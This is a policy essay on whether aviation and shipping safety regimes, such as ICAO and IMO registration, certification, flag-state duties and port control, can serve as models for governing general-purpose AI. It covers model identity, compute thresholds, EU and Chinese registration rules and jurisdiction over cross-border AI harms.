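# Why aviation and shipping safety regimes may not transfer to general-purpose AI

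## How safety rules for aircraft and ships work, and who proposes them for AI

Aircraft and merchant ships routinely cross borders, and each has an international safety regime. In both, states register craft, certify that they are safe, inspect foreign craft that arrive, and investigate accidents. The common rules come from two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aviation and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping. Since 2023, several researchers, a Singaporean minister and the head of a leading AI company have proposed aviation, and in some cases shipping, as a model for governing the most capable AI.

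Some people who propose aviation or shipping safety regimes as a model for AI want a regulator that can stop a company from releasing a product. Others want a body that sets standards for governments, as ICAO and IMO do. The difference is large, because neither ICAO nor IMO licenses aircraft or ships. It is easiest to see by following one airliner and one cargo ship through the system.

### An airliner

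The aviation regime is based on the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. The convention applies only to civil aircraft, not to those in military, customs or police service.

Suppose a French company designs and builds an airliner, and a Portuguese airline buys it and registers it in Portugal. The aircraft now has Portuguese nationality and must carry marks that show it. Portugal is its state of registry. No other state can validly register it at the same time, although the owner may move it to another register. Any other member state may ask Portugal who owns the aircraft, and Portugal has to answer.

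Portugal must also issue the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and the licences of its pilots and crew, or validate those issued by another state. ICAO's standards, which fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, set the minimum that national requirements should meet. A state that departs from a standard must give notice of the difference, and it is free to be stricter, as SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* explains. Under Article 33 of the convention, other states must accept Portugal's certificates if the requirements behind them meet or exceed the international minimum. In that case, Brazil does not have to test the aircraft again.

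The airline needs Brazil's permission to run a scheduled service to São Paulo, because each state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The aircraft carries its registration and airworthiness certificates, the crew's licences and a log book. When it lands, Brazilian officials may search it and inspect those papers, as long as they cause no unreasonable delay. In Brazil it must obey Brazilian air rules, which have to be the same for aircraft of every nationality.

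If it crashes there and someone dies, Brazil must open an inquiry. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture are each entitled to appoint a representative, which in this case brings in Portugal and France. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation branch, says these representatives may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all the relevant evidence. A state that lost citizens in the crash may send an expert with narrower rights. ICAO's own officials take part only if Brazil asks them to. This arrangement lets the country that oversees the design see directly what went wrong, which matters because the same defect may be present in hundreds of other aircraft.

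### A cargo ship

Shipping is governed by several treaties rather than a single one like the Chicago Convention. A 1948 convention founded the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which first met in 1959 and has 176 member states, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The main safety treaty is the 1974 convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). More broadly, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) governs which state may do what to a ship. In *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (2026), the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) places states' powers and duties towards private vessels, both their own and foreign ones, at the core of shipping law.

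If a Greek company registers its bulk carrier in Panama, Panama becomes the flag state. It must keep the ship on a register, exercise jurisdiction over the ship and its crew, and take measures to ensure the ship's safety at sea. The ship may sail under only one flag. FAO, the UN agency for food and fisheries, explains that a ship with two nationalities would raise conflicts between legal systems and might escape the jurisdiction of every state.

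Panama has to put SOLAS into its own law and certify that the ship complies. Some governments do this badly. The IMO concedes in *Implementation, Control and Coordination* that some countries lack the expertise, experience and resources for the job. It also notes that casualty rates and detentions differ significantly between ships whose flag states have a well-staffed maritime administration and those whose flag states do not.

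The ship then reaches Rotterdam, where Dutch inspectors may board it. If it does not meet IMO standards, they can detain it until the owner has made repairs. Governments meant this system, called port state control, as a backup to the flag state, but IMO reports that experience has shown it can be extremely effective. Nine regional agreements now coordinate the inspections, including one for Europe and the North Atlantic that covers Rotterdam.

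Flag states open inquiries into accidents at sea more often than states of registry open inquiries into accidents in the air, because much of a voyage takes place on the high seas, where there is no territorial state to open one. When a serious accident on the high seas harms another state's people, ships or waters, UNCLOS requires the flag state to hold an inquiry and the other state to cooperate. A 2008 IMO code covers how states investigate, and an IMO sub-committee studies their reports for trends that call for new rules.

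### National regulators and international bodies

A state acted at every step in these two journeys. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation on the state's behalf. It deals directly with companies. It approves aircraft designs, certifies airlines and can ground an aircraft model or an airline. Other countries have their own civil aviation authorities.

ICAO's members are governments, and governments are what it audits. It describes applying its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", and refers questions about a country's compliance to that country's regulator. It cannot close a route or condemn an airline for poor safety (Global Issues, *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, 2021). The state beneath an airspace decides whether to restrict it.

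Member states carry out the penalties that exist. Another entry in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two, both part of the convention's procedure for disputes. States in the ICAO Assembly may suspend the voting power of a member that defaults on its duties. If the ICAO Council decides that an airline is not conforming to a final decision in such a dispute, every member must keep that airline out of its airspace.

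IMO similarly audits its member states and refers questions about a particular vessel to the national maritime administration. Mandatory audits of all member states began on 1 January 2016, according to IMO's *Implementation of Instruments Support*. IMO has around 300 international staff in London, which is hardly enough to inspect the world's fleet.

An "FAA for AI" would be a national regulator, and an "ICAO for AI" would be an international body that relies on national regulators. One country can set up a national regulator by itself, but the regulator's powers cover only companies and products within that country's reach. An international body can cover many countries, but those countries must first have regulators that can apply its standards and be audited. When Portugal joined the aviation regime, it had, or had to build, an authority that could examine an aircraft. Few governments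 have anything comparable for AI.

### What the proposals would regulate

General-purpose AI models are large computer systems that developers train on vast amounts of data. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

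Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that using a finished AI system takes relatively little compute (computing hardware and the processing it does) compared with building one, so many firms and states can use even the most advanced models once they have access. Aircraft are also far easier to obtain than aircraft factories, but a finished model, unlike an aircraft, can be copied for another owner at almost no cost.

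General-purpose AI is a model that can do many different tasks and was not built for one stated use. The same model may draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Trager and colleagues add the condition that the model's capabilities must be sufficient to pose risks to public safety. The two definitions can cover different models, because a model may lose its place at the frontier within a year and remain just as dangerous. By then it may also be much easier to obtain.

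### Who proposes what

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, makes the broadest comparison. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), an article in The Straits Times, reports on a post she published on 17 September 2026. Teo described the thousands of standards and regulations that govern how companies build and service aircraft and how authorities manage airports and airspace, along with the training that aviation firms must give their staff. She argued that without such assurances, neither passengers nor crew would board and civil aviation would never have grown. She said AI will need "similar set-ups" in time.

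In Lee's account, Teo points to civil aviation as a whole and does not choose between a national regulator like the FAA and an international body like ICAO. The practical steps in the post are mostly national: developing tests for AI systems, strengthening Singapore's ability to evaluate advanced models and giving companies guidance. The international step is a forum where researchers agree on priorities. The statement therefore supports the goal of a transport-style regime more than any particular design. Its argument about trust also applies only partly to AI. Air passengers who doubt an airline can stay at home, and airlines lose money when enough of them do. Someone whose hospital goes offline in an AI-assisted cyberattack had no such choice, so customer demand will put less pressure on developers to prevent that sort of harm.

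*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, is more specific. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He proposes regulation explicitly modeled on the FAA, with mandatory testing of AI models above a compute threshold and a government power to block their release. The FAA is a national regulator, and Amodei writes mainly about US policy. He calls aircraft, along with cars and drugs, the best analogy "at least at the current stage", but thinks the most powerful systems may come to look more like weaponizable nuclear material, which would call for stricter measures.

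*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work that international bodies might do for AI among four possible institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

| Possible institution | Main work | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IMO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
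| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI or spread access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, compute and models together for safety research | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER |

Only the Advanced AI Governance Organization resembles a transport agency. Ho and colleagues suggest it could harmonise regulation, so that countries do not each have to work out their own safety rules and companies do not face different rules in each country. It could also monitor compliance where states have a reason to undercut each other.

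The mildest form of monitoring is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO, IMO and the anti-money-laundering body FATF go somewhat further and check whether a country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The IAEA's nuclear inspections are more intrusive still, and the AI counterpart might be the inspection of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. An "ICAO for AI" would be in the middle of this range, checking on governments rather than sending its own inspectors into developers' data centres.

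The paper acknowledges that international standard-setting is slow compared with AI development, and that states need a reason to take part. The organisation would also have to decide which systems to exempt, since billions of people already use AI in some form. The paper concludes that such a body may be valuable if the risks are global and no country's technical defences are enough by themselves.

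Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries that the new organisation has not certified, much as states "prohibit flights from jurisdictions without ICAO-certification". This comparison blurs the difference between ICAO and its members. ICAO audits states, but it does not issue a certificate that opens or closes another country's airspace. Each state judges for itself whether foreign certificates rest on adequate requirements. An AI organisation modelled faithfully on ICAO would audit states, and governments would then decide whether to act on the findings.

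Trager and colleagues deliberately include certification in their proposal. An International AI Organization would certify states' regulatory systems, and domestic regulators would oversee AI companies. They limit the plan to civilian AI, as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, arguing that military arms control would be slower and harder. The two 2023 papers are not independent endorsements of the transport model. Robert Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie worked on both, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft co-authored at least one of them.

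The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts from different precedents. It proposes a framework centred on the United Nations and draws lessons from the bodies for nuclear energy, climate science, trade and health. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who co-led that project, had also co-written the paper with Trager. People who work on the subject evidently borrow parts of these models, which is a good reason to examine the transport regimes part by part as well.

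### A test for each part

AI obviously does not look like an aircraft. That settles little, since a bulk carrier does not look much like one either, and similar institutions govern both. What matters is whether the facts that make a safety measure work for aircraft or ships also hold for AI. For each part of the regime there are five things to ask:

1. What does it do for aircraft or ships?
2. Which fact about them does it depend on? Such a fact is a condition.
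3. Does general-purpose AI meet that condition?
4. If not, what could do the same job?
5. How would anyone find out that it was failing?

Pilot licensing keeps incompetent people away from the controls. It depends on an airliner having a small, identifiable crew whom an authority can examine beforehand and whose papers an inspector can check on landing. General-purpose AI meets this condition poorly because a popular model has millions of users, most of whom need no special skill, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it.

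A developer that keeps the weights can provide a partial substitute by verifying who its customers are before giving them access to the riskiest functions, such as help with finding software flaws. This check would have failed if people turned away by one company got the same help from another, or from a model on their own machine, but somebody would have to look for such cases. IMO can tell strong flag states from weak ones because ports record detentions and governments report casualties, by ship and by flag. Without such records, a substitute for AI could fail for years before anyone noticed.

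## Deciding what to register

An airworthiness certificate is of little use unless an inspector can tell which aircraft it describes. Accident investigators also need to match an aircraft or ship to its records, as do governments that want to ground or detain one. Aviation and shipping both use registration for this, but in different ways.

### Aircraft marks and ship numbers

The Chicago Convention required the Portuguese airliner to carry nationality marks. It also requires states to send ICAO what data they can on who owns and controls the aircraft on their registers that regularly fly abroad. ICAO gives the data to other members that ask.

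Annex 7 to the convention covers aircraft marks. The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia's *Aircraft Nationality and Registration Marks* (2022) turns the annex into detailed national rules. A Malaysian aeroplane carries the characters 9M and a group of letters that the authority assigns. These marks must be at least 50 centimetres high under the wing and 30 centimetres high on the fuselage or tail. The aeroplane must also have a fireproof plate near the main entrance with the same marks, which investigators can still read after a fire. When the aircraft leaves the Malaysian register, the holder of its registration certificate must remove the marks and the plate.

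An aircraft sold abroad gets new registration marks, but a ship keeps its IMO number (the letters IMO followed by seven digits) even if its flag, name and owner change. The current scheme, adopted in December 2025 (IMO, 2025), makes the number mandatory for passenger ships of 100 gross tonnage or more and cargo ships of 300 or more. The number appears on the ship's certificates and is permanently marked on the ship itself.

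According to IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026), a ship's identification number stays the same for the ship's life and is never given to another ship. S&P Global, the company that allocates the numbers, asks for more than thirty details of the ship, including the builder's hull number, the date of keel-laying and the power of each engine. If two states register the same ship, its status in IMO's database becomes "unknown". Shipping companies also have permanent numbers. When companies merge, the surviving company keeps its number and the absorbed company's number is never used again.

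All this depends on physical facts about ships. A ship can be in only one place at a time, so if the same number is recorded in Lagos and Singapore on the same day, at least one record is false. Building a ship takes a shipyard many months and a lot of money, so few new ones appear, and each leaves a trail of records. A refit can change the engines and even the type of ship, but the hull remains. Nobody can copy a tanker overnight or easily hide one. Fraud still happens, and IMO's database lists ships that member states have declared fraudulently registered, but each case involves a large object that other people can see.

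### What counts as the same model

A model's weights are a file, so in one respect they are easier to identify than a ship. A hash, a short code computed from the file, shows whether two copies are identical. But it doesn't show how many copies exist, where they are or who is running them, and changing a single weight out of billions produces a different hash.

People often change a model's weights. In fine-tuning, someone trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it better at legal work. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, usually on the older model's outputs. The new model can behave much like the old one without containing any of its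 weights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledges in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* that distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

The product that people use may also contain several models. A coding assistant can send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one, search the web, and run the programs it writes. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from such additions and from letting a model do more work on each request. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in a system that generates many answers or reasons at length. A company could therefore make a registered model considerably more dangerous without changing its weights.

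### One model after a year

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and publishes the weights. The European Commission's rough formula for the training compute of many language models is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For this model, that is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

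A year later there are 10,000 exact copies, 200 fine-tuned versions, 50 products and a handful of other descendants. The number of models in a register now depends on the rule for what counts as a new one. Three possible rules are:

- Any change to the weights makes a new model.
- The EU guidelines apply. Whatever the original developer does after the start of the main training run belongs to the same model. Another organisation's modification makes a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.
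- A model is new if tests show a significant change in what it can do.

The table applies them to invented numbers. It assumes that ten of the fine-tuned versions have significantly different capabilities.

| What exists after a year | Number | Any change to weights | EU guidelines | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copies | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
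| Developer's improved version | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer's compressed version | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other people's fine-tuned versions | 200 | 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Another company's retrained version, using half the original compute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merger with a different model of similar size | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Smaller model trained on the original's outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Products that leave the weights alone | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
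| **Models to register** | | **206** | **3 or 4** | **14** |

A regulator can easily apply the first rule to any file it has, but most of the 206 resulting entries would be trivial variants. For example, a hobbyist who adjusted a model to write better limericks would have to register it.

The EU rule gives a short list because of its one-third threshold. For a given model, compute rises in proportion to training tokens, so an outsider would have to use about 6.7 trillion tokens before the modification counted. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take 100 million tokens, or 0.0005 percent of the original training. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove the safety controls built into a model. The change a safety regulator would most want to know about may therefore be among those that need the least compute.

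The Commission set the bar high because, as its *General FAQ* explains, most people who adapt a model should be able to do so without taking on a developer's legal duties. The guidelines add that the original developer can foresee how the risk will change unless the modification is very large. This implies that the developer should account for smaller modifications when it assesses its own model. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it leaves the authorities with no list of the modified models.

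The same guidelines can be read in two ways on merging. Averaging two files takes almost no compute, so the result would fall far below the one-third threshold. But an annex counts the compute used to produce the merged weights toward the new model's total, which would put the merge easily over the threshold. For distillation, the annex leaves out the compute used to train the parent. If the smaller model in the example has 30 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, its training takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Even if its developer had to add the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, the total would probably stay well under the 10^25 operations at which the EU's strictest duties begin.

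Counting by capability comes closest to what a safety regulator cares about. It is also the most expensive rule, because somebody has to test all 200 fine-tuned versions to find the ten that matter.

None of the three rules counts exact copies of a model separately. In aviation, two airliners of the same design each have their own registration marks, which makes sense because one may be badly maintained while the other is in perfect order. Copies of a model do not wear out. The important differences between them are who runs them, for what purpose and with which safeguards, and a register of models contains none of that.

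### Training runs and model versions

The main alternatives to registering the model are to register the training run, the model version, the deployed service, the developer, the data centre or the chip. Some governments already use one or more of these options.

The EU comes closest to registering training runs. Its 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Because companies plan their compute in advance, they may have to do this before training begins. The notification must state the expected compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate, which the guidelines allow to be off by 30 percent. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The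 Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Early notification has an advantage over ship registration, which usually happens when the ship is ready for service. The regulator learns of the model while only one copy exists, held by a company with a known address.

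The weakness is the compute threshold. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and uses it largely because developers can estimate it fairly easily. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the EU figure. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the government has revoked the order.

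A fixed threshold is both too broad and too narrow. As large training runs become routine, a growing share of notifications concerns models that are no longer exceptional. Developers can also stay below the threshold by reusing parts of existing models or using more computation when the model answers. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of notifications but miss more of the models that already escape it. This is a good argument for keeping and using the power to designate individual models, which the EU has.

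Registering every model version would let investigators find out which version was running when an AI system caused harm. Companies that sell access over the internet can replace a model without customers noticing, so a hospital whose AI system gave lethal advice in March may be running a different version when investigators arrive in June. The EU instead treats a developer's successive versions as one model and requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date. This is less work, and probably enough if the documentation records each change and its date. Neither approach covers versions that other people make from open weights and share among themselves.

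### Services

China registers services. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers must file generative AI services that are open to the public and can influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. Local offices had separately registered 105 applications that used a model already on file. In the example above, such a system could cover many of the 50 products that all three model rules leave out, but it would not cover a model that someone downloads and runs privately.

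The EU has a database for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Each entry covers a system with a particular intended purpose, so a general-purpose model that could screen applicants does not appear in the database unless a company offers it for that purpose.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these rules' duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties are delayed by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The guide adds that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force, so the duty to notify large training runs still applies.

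A company may decide that its system does not count as high-risk even though it falls into one of the listed areas. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Commission wanted the amendment to stop requiring such companies to register. The final law keeps the duty but requires less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Without registration, an authority would have no easy way to find the companies that had exempted themselves, and so no way to check whether they were right.

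### Developers, data centres and chips

Developers are easier to track than models because they have employees, bank accounts and a legal address, and only a small number of them can afford to work at the frontier. A register of developers could also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. IMO's company numbers offer a precedent, including for what to do when two firms merge. But a register of developers would miss everyone else who ends up with a capable model, including the people behind the 200 fine-tuned versions in the example and possibly a thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model.

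A data centre is large, expensive and immobile, which makes it easier to find than a ship. A register of data centres would show where someone could do a major training run or serve millions of users, but not whether anyone was doing so, since the same building may host weather forecasts, online shops and AI training for hundreds of customers. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari discusses, want the US government to make cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. Ansari points out that these checks are easier for training than for use. A training run usually means one big customer and a long booking, whereas a finished model receives enormous numbers of requests, many of them from other software.

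Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. Of the candidates, this is the closest to an IMO number. A chip is one object in one place, ordinary companies cannot make it, and it remains the same chip when its owner sells it. But chips are much easier to hide than ships, and a large training run uses thousands of them. The proposal is also only to explore the idea.

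A chip register would be most useful as a check on the other registers. One of the European Commission's worked examples uses a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at about half that rate on average. About 2,600 such chips would pass 10^25 operations in 90 days. If a company owned that many and had never notified a training run, a regulator would have good reason to ask what it had used them for, though the answer might be innocent.

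This would do little to help with modified models. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens would take one chip about 67 hours, or sixteen chips a little over four hours. A customer could rent sixteen chips from a cloud company for an afternoon, and the modified model would not appear in a register of chips, data centres or large training runs.

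## Deciding which state answers for an AI system

When Panama registers a bulk carrier, it takes on a duty to keep that ship safe. No state takes on a comparable duty when a company notifies the European Commission of a training run or files a service with the Chinese authorities. Governments learn from these filings that an AI system exists, but the filings do not determine which government must act when the system does harm in another country, as nationality does for ships and aircraft.

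### One nationality for each ship or aircraft

The high seas belong to no state, so the law of the sea gives each ship a nationality and makes one state responsible for it there. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS; United Nations, 1982) lets every state decide which ships may fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, apart from exceptional cases. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience can claim neither nationality, and other states may treat it as stateless.

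Article 94 lists what the flag state must do in return. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. Its officers must be properly qualified, and its crew must suit its size and equipment. If another state has clear grounds to think the flag state is neglecting a ship, it may report this to the flag state, which must then investigate.

A flag keeps other governments from interfering with a ship because the flag state has undertaken to control it, as Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) explains in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*. But UNCLOS does not define the "genuine link" it requires between a ship and its flag state. The UN's International Law Commission introduced the phrase in 1956, when shipowners were moving to Panama, Liberia and Honduras for lower taxes and lighter rules. The commission left the phrase undefined because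 national practice varied so much.

In 1999 ITLOS, the law of the sea tribunal, decided what follows when a ship has no genuine link to its flag state. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the nationality of the *Saiga*, a ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that state had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states do their job better and gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration. Under Article 94, a state that finds evidence of poor control can only report it to the flag state.

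An aircraft's state of registry must do more than issue certificates and licences. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention also requires it to ensure that aircraft carrying its nationality mark obey local air rules wherever they fly.

Leasing complicates this. If the Portuguese airline leases its airliner to a Brazilian airline for six years, the aircraft is still Portuguese, so Portugal remains responsible for its airworthiness and for the licences of a crew it has no contact with. Article 83 bis, an amendment in force since 1997, lets the two governments agree to move those duties to Brazil. According to *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (Vaugeois, 2026), the amendment has 182 parties.

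An agreement can cover air rules, radio licences, crew licences and airworthiness certificates. Portugal is then no longer responsible for whatever it has transferred. Other states do not have to accept the change until the agreement is on ICAO's public register or one of the two governments has told them directly. The aircraft carries a certified summary of the agreement so an inspector in a third country can see which authority to call.

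Safety responsibilities for an aircraft don't transfer from one state to another without a specific agreement, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015). ICAO has no legal authority to review the substance of these agreements, so if Portugal wants to transfer duties to Brazil, it has to judge for itself whether Brazil can carry them out. States had registered 365 such agreements by October 2015.

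All of this depends on a ship or aircraft having one register and, at any given time, one operator. It also depends on the responsible state being willing to act, and states have a mixed record of doing so in shipping.

### Flags of convenience and false flags

A shipowner can choose among many flags. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* distinguishes closed registries, which accept only ships tied to the country by ownership or crew, from open registries, which also accept foreign-owned ships. No binding international rules govern registration itself. A 1986 convention would set some, but it cannot take effect until 40 states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage join, and only 15 had joined by March 2020.

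A flag of convenience is a valid registration in a state with which the owner has little connection, often chosen for low cost or light rules. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet, measured by carrying capacity, now uses open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the old worry about them has largely faded, because Liberia and the Marshall Islands have become respected flag states despite having few resources. A registry can supervise its ships with a few offices in shipping hubs, reputable private inspection societies and a readiness to remove substandard ships from its register. On this view, a flag state's willingness to control its ships matters more than its size or its distance from the owners.

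The trade journal Lloyd's List calls some ship registries "flags of deceit" because they knowingly shelter the shadow fleet, a group of ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil, mainly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The tankers are validly registered, so other states can do little about them outside their own ports.

A ship sails under a false flag when it claims to be registered in a state that has not registered it. S&P Global's *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance* (2025) explains that a ship is labelled "flag false" once that state's flag administration confirms that the ship is not on its register. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, after finding about 73 ships misusing its flag.

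IMO has identified 587 ships flying false flags, and nearly 40 states have reported misuse of their flags, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*. Fraudsters pose as national registries, using convincing websites and forged papers. Some ships have claimed the flag of a country that has no international register.

But a ship with a false flag is stateless, so it has no flag state to protect it. Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force used this power for the first time in the Arabian Sea, on the tanker *Soufia 1*, and found from its documents that it was stateless. If the suspicion had been unfounded and the ship had done nothing to justify it, the owner would have been owed compensation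 for any loss.

Published counts of false flags seem to contradict each other, with some rising while others fall. They cover different ships.

| Who counted | What the count covers | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | Ships listed in its database as falsely flagged, in any trade | 529 in April 2026; 587 in November 2026 |
| Windward, a maritime data company | Tankers on international voyages broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry | 290 in early 2026; 275 in the second quarter |
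| Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) | Russia-linked shadow fleet vessels under false flags at one time | 101 in October 2025; 45 at the end of June 2026 |
| CREA | Ships validly registered in Russia | 280 in January 2025; 382 at the end of June 2026 |

IMO's total depends on flag states checking their registers and reporting what they find, so better reporting alone raises it. A ship keeps its false-flag entry until it registers somewhere else. Windward's figures, which The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports, cover only tankers. Windward also estimates that 62 percent of about 430 tankers in the Iranian trade, or about 267 ships, have false flags. This suggests that Iranian oil accounts for most of the tankers Windward counts and explains how the Russian number could halve without the total falling much. CREA's earlier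 figure of 113 covers every shadow vessel that sailed under a false flag at some point between January and September 2025.

CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) attributes the fall from 101 to 45 to detentions. Authorities boarded and detained only about 13 tankers in European and British coastal waters in the first half of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*, so fear of detention must have affected many more ships than detention did. This is good evidence that enforcement can work even after registration has failed, but weaker evidence that the ships became safer. Of the 107 vessels that joined the Russian registry between January 2025 and June 2026, 87 percent were already under sanctions. CREA found that 56 percent, or about 60 ships, had flown a false flag after being sanctioned. Some of these switched before the October peak, but many of the ships that gave up a false flag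 evidently kept trading under a real one.

France, for example, intercepted the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025, and it was out of service for two months. In January 2026 it returned as the *Phoenix*, under the Russian flag.

On paper, these ships now have a state that answers for them. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Although the ship was on Russia's register and Russia had clear legal duties as its flag state, Russia sent no salvage team, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to manage the danger.

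States can respond in two ways. One is to tighten ship registration. In April, the IMO (2026) announced that its Legal Committee had approved the first international guidelines for it. They ask registries to verify applications and keep accurate ownership records (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process*, 2026). The guidelines should help registries that want to avoid fraud, but they cannot do much about registries that welcome the shadow fleet.

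The other option is to remove the protection a ship gets from its flag. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that if a flag state is demonstrably unwilling to control its ships, other states may refuse to recognise its exclusive jurisdiction without disputing the ships' registration. He points out that Britain once authorised the seizure of armed Greek-flagged ships because the Greek authorities could not restrain them. The idea is still only a proposal, and it requires a narrow reading of the *Saiga* judgment. He also admits that unwillingness is hard to prove.

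### Six states and one model

AI systems have no nationality. Suppose a company from state A trains a model in a data centre in state B. A cloud firm from C runs it on servers in D. A user in E gets the model to help break into a bank's computers, and the bank's customers in F lose their savings.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common grounds on which a state can claim authority. The territorial principle covers conduct that takes place in the state or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers a state's own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. Each of the six states has some claim under at least one of these principles.

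| Where the rule looks | State | What that state could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home | A | Order the company to fix or withdraw the model | The company may move, or A may want to protect it |
| Place of training | B | Inspect the data centre's records; restrict the next training run | The finished weights have already left |
| Cloud firm's home | C | Order the firm to cut off the user and hand over its logs | D's law may forbid the firm to comply |
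| Location of the servers | D | Search the servers or disconnect them | The firm can move the model to another country within hours |
| Location of the user | E | Arrest the user | E may not know about the crime, or may not care |
| Location of the harm | F | Open a prosecution; block the service at home | The user and most of the evidence are abroad |

Under Article 92, a ship with six possible flag states would have none. The model also has six states that could answer for it, but no treaty gives any of them a duty as specific as Panama's. A can argue that its developer followed the law and that the crime took place in E, while E can argue that the model came from A. Meanwhile, the victims are in F, which has the least access to anyone responsible.

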